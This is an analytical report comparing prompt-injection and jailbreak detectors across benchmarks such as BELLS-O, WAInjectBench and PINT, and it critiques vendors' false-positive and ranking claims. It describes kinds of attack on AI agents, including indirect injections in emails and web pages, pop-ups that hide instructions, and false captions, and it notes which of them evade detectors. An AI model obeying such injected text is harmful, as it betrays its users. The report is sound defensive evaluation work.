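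Fomin also trained a classifier to guess which dataset a text came from. Using the same activations as the probe, it was right 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign texts, so knowing that a text came from one of them is enough to label it. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because five datasets with a more even mix still lost 12.5 points on average.

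To look for individual cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. If feature *j* has weight *w*ⱼ in the full classifier and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset *i* is left out, its retention is

*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ.

A feature has a retention of 10 percent if its weight drops from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out of training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 50 percent. But removing those 14 hardly changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard methods for reducing dependence on particular sources changed the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so developers can't easily fix the problem in training.

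The 8.4 points may partly reflect how the LODO figure is calculated. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales may differ, which can lower the AUC even if each probe ranks its own test texts well. The accuracies in the table avoid this problem but depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

Other designs also lose accuracy on new sources, by varying amounts. Gate AI lost about 3 points of F1 in its own LODO run. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a vendor's small neural network. Its first version did well on texts from its training sources but had an F1 of 46 percent on the deepset prompts. If 37 percent of those prompts were attacks, as in Fomin's copy, flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 54 percent.

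### Existing detectors at matched false-positive rates

Fomin ran several existing detectors on the same texts. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its FPR on benign datasets matched the other detector's. The probe's results again come from LODO.

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
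| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 as a judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

The paper's introduction claims that the probe beats all three on indirect attacks at a matched FPR. The paper's own figures support this for two of them, but Prompt Guard 2 caught almost twice as many indirect injections as the probe at an FPR of 0.4 percent.

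Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction is also limited evidence that it can detect attacks. Every prompt in that category includes the same system prompt about protecting a password, so a detector that flags the system prompt would score 100 percent whatever the attacker wrote. The category has no benign prompts to reveal whether a detector is doing this.

Fomin also tested injections in tool results. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have no score in this category because they can't process the tool descriptions in these texts. The probe caught 87.9 percent of the attacks at an FPR of 3 percent, but detection depended on the base model. In LODO at the default threshold, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9 percent, while one on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

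### Four prompts for the same judge

The judge's poor result on indirect injections is partly due to its prompt. Fomin tested the same Llama model as a judge with four prompts, on 10,054 texts from three injection datasets and three benign ones.

| Prompt for the judge | Indirect injections caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
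| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack made the judge better on both counts. Giving it the role of an analyst made it flag far more of everything, including 91.1 percent of the benign emails in the BIPIA dataset, so it would be useless in the mail assistant. Fomin excluded a fifth prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, because the judge ran out of space before giving a verdict on the attacks.

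The comparison with existing detectors used the judge's plain prompt, which caught the fewest injections of the four prompts. The probe led the judge by 58 points with that prompt, but by only 22 with the prompt that included examples, at about the same FPR. A published result for a judge should therefore include the full prompt.

Some detectors depend much less on the prompt template than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five models fine-tuned as detectors, each with seven prompt templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1 point across templates, while Google's ShieldGemma 2B varied by 20.7 points.

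### What leaving out a dataset misses

LODO removes only what is peculiar to one dataset, so if two datasets share an origin or a method, the training data still contain prompts similar to those in the test set. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left them out one at a time, the probe's accuracy on them was 71.1 percent. When he left out both at once, it fell to 44.6 percent. The same experiment with jailbreaks and with indirect injections lowered accuracy by at most one point, so training on a related dataset doesn't always help. Fomin also found exact duplicates shared between benign datasets, about 10.5 percent in all, which may slightly inflate the LODO results.

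Test collections can contain very different texts but share the same attack method. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) takes a detector trained on Enron emails and tests it on other collections, including Hillary Clinton's emails and Wikipedia. On documents cut to 100 words, the AUC was at least 0.9996 in every collection, so the detector had clearly learned more than the vocabulary of Enron's staff. But every attack was an injection placed at the midpoint of a document, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch other attacks. For documents of natural length, the threshold also had to take length into account.

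Outsiders can't run LODO on a hosted service or a finished product, because they can't retrain it. But they can choose test data that its developers probably did not train it on. Jacob and colleagues checked, as far as they could, that PromptShield's evaluation texts did not overlap with the training sets of Prompt Guard, InjecGuard and Protect AI's detectors.

### Test texts in the training data

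Such checks depend on what developers disclose. Liu found only two detectors whose publications allowed a proper audit. For PIGuard, Liu searched the training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. This method finds copied attacks but misses paraphrased ones.

A detector can also be exposed to test texts through its base model. Most detectors start from a general language model already trained on a large part of the public web. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark, points out that test items posted online may enter the training data of later models. Researchers can sometimes detect this contamination afterwards but can't undo it. If a model was trained on a public jailbreak collection along with its title or labels, a detector built on that model may recognise those jailbreaks more easily. LODO doesn't prevent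 this, because it excludes the collection only from the detector's own training.

One dataset in Fomin's study, the mail contest, avoids this problem. The contest took place after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model cannot have been trained on the entries. When Fomin left the contest out of the probe's training data, the probe caught 71.4 percent of the entries, which suggests that it relies on more than memorization.

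Young compared ten detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0 percent, but only 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young names contamination as a possible reason. However, the public set has 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10, so a detector that rarely flags anything will score much lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent. According to Young's totals, it caught about 22 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent of the harmful new ones, so its accuracy fell mostly because the new set has a smaller share of harmless prompts.

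By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard still shows a real drop, from about 90 percent to between 29 and 36 percent. This drop doesn't prove contamination, because the new prompts read like ordinary professional questions, and Young acknowledges that this difference in style could explain the gap. Some labels are also debatable. One printed example asks what protects against social engineering, a question many reviewers would call harmless.

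Keeping test prompts private prevents most contamination, and the security company Lakera does this with its PINT benchmark. Another option is to use prompts created after the detector was built.

### Attacks newer than the detector

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024), which predates BELLS-O by two years, proposes three groups of tests. Established tests use existing datasets of well-known failures to compare detectors. Emerging tests are small collections of recent failures, gathered from research papers, online forums and vulnerability reports, and show how a detector handles problems its developers may not have known about. The third group covers agents and other complex systems. *BELLS* also suggests that independent third parties run some emerging tests privately, and that tests move into the established group as they age.

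According to the OECD's catalogue entry for *BELLS*, detectors should be tested on types of jailbreak that appeared after their release. The 2024 *BELLS* paper was mostly a plan. Its only finished test, in the group for agents, consists of 200 records of a model playing text adventures. In half of them, the model was instructed to behave unethically.

Piet and colleagues later applied the idea using dated prompts, and the miss rate of their unchanged detector rose to 5.5 percent over nine months. Many of the losses in Fomin's table are larger. Prompts from different sources may be harder for a detector than later prompts from similar sources, although the two studies used different detectors.

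An attack's publication date doesn't guarantee that a detector hasn't seen it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), discussing tests of programming models, warns that a company may see material before it becomes public. Once a test is public, later models can also train on it. Testers therefore have to decide for each detector which attacks are new enough. If one detector came out in January and another in June, only attacks from after June count as new to both. If a provider updates its hosted detector every week, testers have almost no time to run such a test. A jailbreak posted in July may also just reword one from January, in which case the test shows only that the detector hasn't seen that wording.

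### Web pages instead of chat messages

Many suites consist mainly of prompts that a person might type into a chat window, but a web agent, a model that operates a browser for its user, reads comments, image captions, buttons and screenshots. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 991 malicious and 2,707 benign pieces of page text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 benign images. The attacks come from six earlier studies. Two people checked each malicious text for an explicit instruction to the agent.

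The benign texts belong to the same four categories as the attacks, so a detector cannot infer the label from the category. Different programs wrote the benign and malicious captions, which could have made their styles differ. Liu and colleagues therefore regenerated the benign captions with the program used for the malicious ones, and still found no false alarms.

They tested five text detectors, five image detectors, and combinations within each group. None of the detectors in the main test had been trained on attacks against web agents. The table gives detection rates for PromptArmor, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify text, for the larger Prompt Guard 2, and for all five text detectors combined. The combined rate counts a text as detected if any of the five flagged it.

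| Type of text | Explicit instruction | Texts | PromptArmor | Prompt Guard 2 | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page text that asks for personal data | Yes | 62 | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Page text that asks for personal data | No | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other page text | Yes | 114 | 95.6% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Comments and issue reports | Yes | 84 | 60.7% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Emails and messages | Yes | 31 | 54.8% | 0% | 71.0% |
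| Image captions | Yes | 94 | 40.4% | 12.8% | 40.4% |
| Image captions | No | 204 | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Pop-ups | Yes | 216 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Together, the five detectors caught 288 of the 601 texts with an explicit instruction and 17 of the 390 without one. A subtle injection may be just a false statement, such as a wrong price in a caption. A detector given only the caption cannot identify the price as wrong.

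The pop-ups are an exception to the pattern, since they contain explicit instructions but almost all of them went undetected. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extra text that obscures the instruction. When GPT-4o judged screenshots instead, it caught 75 percent of the pages with pop-ups, but it missed every page that an attacker had altered too slightly for a person to notice.

Training on one type of web attack helped only with that type. A classifier trained on some of the malicious comments caught 90 percent of the other malicious comments but no attacks of any other type.

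A chat-style suite usually gives one verdict per prompt, but a web page contains many pieces of text. The five detectors together flagged 2.5 percent of benign comments and issue reports. The pages containing them have 6.7 such texts on average, so if false alarms are independent, about 15.5 percent of harmless pages would trigger at least one false alarm. WAInjectBench tests texts and images one at a time and does not follow an agent through a whole task. Some of its groups are also small. PromptArmor's detection rate of 60.7 percent on the 84 comments and issue reports has a 95 percent interval from about 50 to 71 percent.

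### What a fixed suite can still establish

Attackers who adapt to a detector succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest, so a detection rate from a public suite poorly predicts how many future attacks the detector will stop. It does show whether the detector stops attacks already in circulation, which people can copy without skill. A low rate is more informative than a high one because familiar formats and contamination mostly push scores up. A detector that still misses half of the published attacks it was built to catch has a serious weakness.

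False-alarm rates carry over better, because people writing ordinary office mail aren't trying to get past a detector. An FPR measured on a fixed set of benign texts remains useful as long as the traffic resembles that set. Fomin's result for Enron shows how much the FPR depends on this resemblance, so the mail assistant's company should include a sample of its own mail in the benign set.

A fixed suite can also reveal regressions, even if both versions of a detector were trained on the test texts. An improvement is harder to interpret, because the new version's training data may include test texts that the old version's did not.

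## Who runs the published comparisons, and why do they disagree?

A company that can't build its own suite has to rely on comparisons that others publish, and these disagree widely. Published false-positive rates for Lakera Guard, a hosted detector from the security company Lakera, range from 0.1 to 81.9 percent. Different test texts, labels and settings account for much of the disagreement, but many publishers also include their own detectors in the comparisons.

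### Publishers and their interests

Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez presented GuardBench at a research conference in 2024. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) calls it the first public and independent benchmark of detectors. GuardBench mainly covers IBM's Granite detectors, Llama Guard and a few related models. It is older than most of the detectors now on sale and reports neither cost nor latency.

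Mariaccia and colleagues published their results in July 2025 as BELLS, a name they took from a 2024 plan by Dorn and colleagues. Mariaccia is also an author of BELLS-O. Both benchmarks come from CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris. Waibl and colleagues had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and declare no competing interests. CeSIA has a point of view, since Mariaccia and colleagues call for independent audits of detectors. Poor results for commercial products support that call, but this gives CeSIA no obvious reason to favour one vendor over another.

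Vendors have a more direct interest. Guardrails AI publishes the AI Guardrails Index (2025), which covers 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and hallucination. Waibl and colleagues credit it with reporting latency alongside F1, but point out that Guardrails AI's own products are at the top of most categories. This could happen even if all the figures are accurate, because a company tends to build detectors for the problems it considers important and may then choose the same problems, and similar test data, for its index.

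Constellation Network published its comparison on 26 May 2026, the day it announced Gate AI, so the comparison was part of the product's launch. Lakera also publishes a ranking, based on its private PINT benchmark. Researchers who introduce a new detector also benefit from a good result, even if they sell nothing, because their paper is easier to publish if the detector beats existing ones. Li and Liu, for example, tested Lakera Guard alongside their own InjecGuard.

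Mozilla.ai and Red Hat publish results to help developers use their software. Mozilla.ai puts test results for open detectors in its documentation, and Red Hat compared a pattern filter with a small classifier to demonstrate the EvalHub platform. Both have a reason to make their software look useful, but less reason to favour a particular detector. Their results can still be unreliable, as Mozilla.ai's unexplained false-positive rate for InjecGuard on NotInject shows.

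### General models against dedicated detectors

In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues compared five dedicated detectors with six general language models, which they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. They used 990 plain prompts, ranging from benign to harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks built from them. Every general model scored higher overall than every dedicated detector.

The table shows the best general model, the worst one and four of the dedicated detectors. The paper's summary appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped, so they are switched back here. The summary lists 66.5 percent as Lakera Guard's detection rate on jailbreaks, but that is exactly the average of the paper's rates for it on plain harmful requests. The other detectors' figures show the same pattern.

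| Detector | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | FPR | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting a wide range of misuse requires the general abilities of a large model. They call this a "bitter lesson", after an older observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

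The evidence for a gap between the two groups is weaker than the ranking suggests. Mistral Large leads NVIDIA's NeMo by 0.005, but the paper gives uncertainties of 0.037 and 0.075 for their scores. NeMo is also an awkward example of a specialised detector, because in this test it was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt.

The ranking also depends on what the score includes. The printed figures fit the formula

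score = ½ × [(*D*₁ + *D*₂) / 2 + (1 − FPR)],

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the detection rates for plain harmful requests and for jailbreaks. For GPT-4 this gives (0.867 + 0.985) / 2, or 0.926. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard lose most of their points on plain harmful requests, which contain no attack technique for them to recognise. Mariaccia and colleagues include these requests because they treat misuse detection as one general ability. Without them, LLM Guard's score would be about 0.90, and it would move from ninth place to fourth, ahead of three of the general models.

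A buyer who wants a jailbreak detector might prefer that second ranking, but LLM Guard's FPR of zero probably leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, since the paper's text reports many false alarms from LLM Guard under adversarial conditions.

### How BELLS-O qualified the finding

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers for BELLS-O. They ran each dedicated detector only on its main task, except Lakera Guard, which they ran on every task because it is built for both content moderation and attack detection. Content moderation here means recognising harmful requests or answers that involve no jailbreak. They also added dedicated classifiers that the 2025 study had not ranked, such as Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and PolyGuard. For each task, the table lists the detector with the highest detection rate and any of the next four whose rate was not significantly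 different. For comparison, it also lists two general models on jailbreaks and the best general model on injections.

| Task | Detector | Kind | Detection | FPR | Latency | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation of requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Dedicated | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
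| Moderation of answers | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B | Dedicated | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.107 |
| | PolyGuard-Qwen | Dedicated | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.243 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
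| | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.049 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 s | $0.136 |
| Injections | Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| | PIGuard | Dedicated | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.066 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.136 |

The latency and cost figures for jailbreaks and injections are averages over the datasets for both tasks. All costs are for checking one prompt at a time, so they exclude the large savings that batching can bring on a company's own machines.

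The general models no longer lead on content moderation. Waibl and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the five detectors with the highest detection rates on each set, using the same harmful texts. Qwen3Guard caught 40 requests that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. This difference is not statistically significant, because its p-value of 0.044 is above the stricter limit of 0.005 that they set to account for making ten such comparisons. The difference in speed is clearer, with the median dedicated detector about five times faster than the median general model. Among hosted systems, whose times all include the network, the dedicated ones were about three times faster.

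For practical use, the general models are better at detecting jailbreaks. Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate, but it flagged four fifths of the benign prompts. Every other dedicated detector has a false positive rate above 25 percent, though Prompt Guard 2 exceeds that level only because of the set built around a single benign sentence.

Two dedicated detectors lead on injections by more than 20 points, mostly because of the deepset collection, where PIGuard caught 85.2 percent of the attacks and GPT-5.2 caught 36.5 percent. On the other injection set, Malignant, they caught 99.0 and 96.0 percent. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models only about harm, and many deepset injections ask for nothing very harmful, so a model that correctly answered "not harmful" missed the attack.

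On the jailbreak sets, however, the general models do better because the labels depend on harmful intent. In both injection and jailbreak detection, the group whose instructions or training matched the labels did better, so the results don't show that detecting injections requires a dedicated detector.

BELLS-O also suggests that a more capable model is not always a better detector. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related general models on jailbreaks. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, and in three of those it also caught fewer attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, had a false positive rate of 12.5 percent and a detection rate of 86.4 percent, both lower than GPT-5.2's. The newer model may simply require stronger evidence before labelling a prompt harmful, as a detector with a higher threshold would.

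#### Settings that change the ranking

Some of these results would have been considerably different if the testers had made another reasonable choice. Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful, which put the 8-billion-parameter version first among 24 systems at detecting harmful requests. Counting "controversial" as harmless would have lowered that version's detection rate to 82.3 percent and its rank to 16th.

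They also used the same short prompt for every general model, though it suits some models better than others. In a separate trial on the same requests, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5 to 84.5 percent and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9 to 86.1 percent. A vendor that wanted to show its detector beating Claude could use the short prompt and describe the comparison as uniform.

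A third choice is how to count requests that the provider blocks. Anthropic's safety filter stopped some of the jailbreak prompts before Claude Sonnet 4.6 could give a verdict. The model's FPR on jailbreaks is 14.4 percent if these blocks count as flags, as in the published ranking, and 3.5 percent if they are left out. The first figure is more useful to an operator whose application also stops when the provider blocks a request, while the second better describes the model's own verdicts.

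### Lakera Guard's false-positive rates

Lakera Guard appears in more public tests than most commercial detectors, so its results show how much a single figure can vary with the choice of test. Goehausen and Sousa list the sources of several figures they compare with Gate AI's. The 0.7 percent figure comes from a paper by Palit and colleagues, and the 29.5 percent figure comes from a paper by Chitan, who developed a competing system called ILION.

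| Published FPR | Benign texts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2% | Lakera's internal benchmark | Lakera, with settings tuned for each customer |
| 0.7% | deepset | Palit and colleagues |
| 10.1% | BELLS | Mariaccia and colleagues |
| 12.4% | NotInject | Li and Liu, who developed InjecGuard |
| 14.0% | Model answers to 300 harmless requests | Waibl and colleagues |
| 14.4% | Two injection sets (average of 16.0% on deepset and 12.8% on Malignant) | Waibl and colleagues |
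| 17.4% | Benign prompts from WildGuard | Li and Liu |
| 20.3% | 300 harmless requests | Waibl and colleagues |
| 29.5% | ILION-Bench | Chitan, who developed ILION |
| 81.9% | Three jailbreak sets (average of 53.6%, 95.9% and 96.2%) | Waibl and colleagues |

Constellation Network says its 12.4 and 17.4 percent figures come from independent academic papers. Both come from the paper in which Li and Liu introduced InjecGuard. Li and Liu had no connection with Gate AI, but the comparison included their own detector.

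#### Label rule

The 81.9 percent false-positive rate comes mostly from harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which Waibl and colleagues label benign. If they had labelled prompts by adversarial form instead, most of these flags would count as correct detections. Pooling all 1,945 benign prompts, instead of averaging the three sets, gives about 76 percent. Neither figure helps much in predicting the false-positive rate for an office assistant whose users rarely write such prompts.

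Lakera Guard flagged about 61 of the 300 requests, or 20.3 percent, while none of the other 23 systems flagged more than 2.3 percent. The label rule can't explain Lakera Guard's rate, because those requests are plainly harmless and have no wrapper.

#### Threshold and version

Palit and colleagues report that Lakera Guard had an FPR of 0.7 percent on the deepset collection, while Waibl and colleagues report 16.0 percent on the same collection in BELLS-O. Different thresholds could account for this. Goehausen and Sousa quote an F1 of 82.3 percent from the test by Palit and colleagues. If that test used all 662 prompts, this implies that Lakera Guard caught about 71 percent of the attacks. In BELLS-O it caught 91.6 percent, which gives an F1 of 84.9 percent.

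| Test on deepset | Detection rate | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | about 71% (calculated) | 0.7% | 82.3% |
| Waibl and colleagues | 91.6% | 16.0% | 84.9% (calculated) |

The second test found more attacks but also produced far more false alarms, as expected with a lower threshold. The two tests had similar F1 scores, so comparing only those scores would hide the difference.

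Lakera may also have changed the detector between the tests. Waibl and colleagues ran their content moderation test twice, about six months apart. Lakera Guard's FPR on harmless requests rose from 16.0 to 20.3 percent, and its detection rate on harmful answers rose by 7.8 points. The researchers think a vendor update is the most likely reason, although some of their own test settings had also changed. An undated figure for a hosted detector could therefore be several points off, even with the same test texts and customer settings.

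#### Tuning for each customer

The lowest figure, 0.1 to 0.2 percent, comes from a set that outsiders can't inspect, and Goehausen and Sousa note that Lakera adjusts the detector for each customer during onboarding. Waibl and colleagues used the unadjusted default policy. Tuning could plausibly lower the FPR from 20 percent to well below 1 percent, but it might also lower detection, and the marketing figure is published without a detection rate. To check the figure, a buyer would have to ask for both rates at the same setting and measure them on their own company's mail.

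### Gate AI's first places

Constellation Network writes that Gate AI ranks first on 8 of 16 public benchmarks, second on three and third on one. The preprint by Goehausen and Sousa gives the same counts. These are its eight first places, at the threshold that limits the pooled FPR to 1 percent:

| Dataset | Systems ranked | Measure | Gate AI | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 28 | F1 | 90.8% | 88.0% |
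| LLMail-Inject | 7 | Detection rate | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| SafeGuard | 13 | F1 | 98.7% | 93.0% |
| AdvBench | 3 | Detection rate | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GenTel, goal hijacking | 9 | F1 | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| GenTel, prompt leaking | 9 | F1 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Salad-Data | 6 | F1 | 98.1% | 87.3% |
| WildGuard, benign prompts | 10 | Accuracy | 98.6% | 95.2% |

The number of systems ranked varies between benchmarks because the comparison includes only those with a published result on the same measure. Coming first of 28 on deepset is a much stronger result than coming first of three on AdvBench.

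Goehausen and Sousa copied the other detectors' figures from papers and model cards rather than running the detectors themselves, and they acknowledge that dataset versions, samples and preparation differ. Gate AI's scores come from cross-validation, so its classifier had already trained on other texts from every dataset in the ranking. Few of its rivals can have had that advantage on all these datasets.

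The preprint marks other companies' tests of their own products with an asterisk and treats the results as upper bounds, because those companies' training data may overlap with the dataset. It does not do the same for Gate AI's figures, although these also come from the product's own developers, who know that the training and test texts share sources. By the same rule, Gate AI's figures are upper bounds too.

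A fairer ranking would use Gate AI's leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) result for each dataset. Gate AI's pooled F1 was 2.8 points lower under LODO, and five of the eight leads in the table are no larger than that. The drop varies between datasets, so Gate AI might still rank first on some of these five, but readers can't tell which ones from the published ranking.

Rankings also depend on which rivals a comparison includes. On the same 662 deepset prompts, Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard caught 85.2 percent of attacks with no false alarms. Its F1 of 92.0 percent is higher than Gate AI's 90.8 percent and the 88.0 percent that the preprint lists for the best rival. PIGuard may have been trained on some of these prompts too, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better detector. But Gate AI ranks first on deepset only among the results its developers collected.

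#### The other benchmarks

Gate AI ranks first, second or third on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Constellation Network writes that the remaining four either have no comparable published result or put Gate AI within statistical noise of the leader. One of the four does lack a comparable result. On the other three, the preprint ranks Gate AI fourth of 10 (NotInject), fifth of 12 (HarmBench) and seventh of 16 (BIPIA).

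Sampling noise doesn't explain at least two of these differences. HarmBench contains only attacks, so an F1 score can be converted to a detection rate. Gate AI's F1 of 94.3 percent corresponds to a detection rate of 89.3 percent on 317 texts, with a 95 percent interval from about 85 to 92 percent. The leader's F1 of 98.9 percent corresponds to a detection rate of 97.8 percent, which is above that interval. On NotInject, the leader's false positive rate is 0.3 percent, below the interval for Gate AI, which starts at about 1.4 percent.

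#### Gate AI against Lakera Guard

The company's announcement puts Gate AI's FPR at about a sixth of Lakera Guard's on NotInject and a seventeenth on benign WildGuard prompts. The company's preprint gives Gate AI higher FPRs on the same sets, 2.7 percent on NotInject and 1.4 percent on WildGuard. With those figures, Gate AI's rate is between a fifth and a quarter of Lakera Guard's on NotInject and about a twelfth on WildGuard.

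Constellation Network also compares the two products in a chart of seven benchmarks "at per-dataset matched FPR". Only two of the seven comparisons use matched rates. NotInject and the benign WildGuard prompts contain no attacks, so there is no detection rate to compare. For the three GenTel sets, Lakera Guard's FPR was not available, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate AI's to 1 percent. The largest lead in the chart, 99.5 against 69.3 percent, is on one of these three sets. These exceptions appear in both publications but not in the chart's title.

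In the two matched comparisons, Gate AI's F1 is 88.7 percent against 82.3 percent on deepset, and 83.9 percent against 80.9 percent on ILION-Bench. The ILION-Bench result is at an FPR of 29.5 percent, which would be far too high for the mail assistant. In both comparisons, Gate AI also had the advantage of training on texts from the same dataset and of a threshold chosen on the test texts.

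## Should the test prompts be public?

Gate AI's ranking uses datasets that anyone can download. This lets readers repeat the tests, but it also lets vendors train on the prompts. Lakera published the scores from its Prompt Injection Test (PINT) but kept the prompts private.

### What PINT contains

Lakera released the first version in 2024, with 3,007 English inputs in five categories.

| Category | Contents |
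|---|---|
| Public injections | Attacks from public injection datasets |
| Internal injections | Attacks from Lakera's own database, some of them from its online game Gandalf |
| Hard negatives | Harmless texts with words or patterns common in injections |
| Chat | Real messages from users to chatbots |
| Documents | Public documents from the internet |

Lakera writes that the ratio of attacks to benign texts closely matches what it sees in real use, but the announcement doesn't give the ratio. If one text in 100 were an attack, the set would contain about 30 attacks, too few to rank detectors. Either attacks make up much more than 1% of the texts Lakera sees, or the ratio matches real traffic only loosely.

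The code and results are public under a licence that allows free reuse. The mail assistant's company could therefore run PINT's code on a test set made from its own mail, but it would have to request Lakera's prompts. Lakera invites requests from researchers whose work would benefit from the data, and from hackers and vendors who want to help improve it.

Lakera also promises that Lakera Guard "is not - and will never be - directly trained" on any of the inputs. This rules out the crudest form of cheating, but because the promise covers only direct training, Lakera could still train the detector on other attacks from the same internal database. Detectors usually do better on texts from sources they have trained on. Lakera could also compare several versions on PINT and release the one with the best score.

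### The case for secrecy

In its webinar announcement, *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, Lakera argues from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to Lakera, developers have overfitted to all the public benchmarks for injection detectors, so 99 percent accuracy on one of them is weak evidence of protection in practice. PINT includes a mechanism for producing new versions of its dataset if developers overfit to it too.

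Contamination is a problem for public tests. Liu, for example, found BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest website but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions.

Truong and colleagues also review economic models of how people respond when they don't know exactly what an evaluator will reward. In one, the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. A developer who wants to avoid a bad result then has to work on everything that either set rewards. Similarly, a vendor that doesn't know whether the next test will emphasise emails or chat messages has a reason to handle both. This conclusion depends on the models' assumptions, and they acknowledge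 that openness can be better when developers respond to a known test by making real improvements.

Lakera's claim that public benchmarks have become uninformative goes too far. Waibl and colleagues found that Lakera Guard itself flagged 16 percent of the benign prompts in the public deepset collection, which is useful for a buyer to know. HiddenLayer still recommends four public collections. PINT also uses some public data. The webinar page describes it as a test that works "without relying on known public datasets", yet one of its five categories consists of inputs from such datasets. Even though Lakera keeps its selection secret, a rival may have trained on those inputs before Lakera selected them.

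### What outsiders cannot check

Dorn and colleagues single out Lakera's data in their argument against secrecy. They write that because detectors are critical to safety, evaluating them should be an open process. Otherwise, neither developers nor users can trust the systems they rely on. With a private set, outsiders can't see whether a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper counts as an attack, though that choice alone can reverse a ranking. They also can't find wrong labels, duplicates or badly chosen benign texts.

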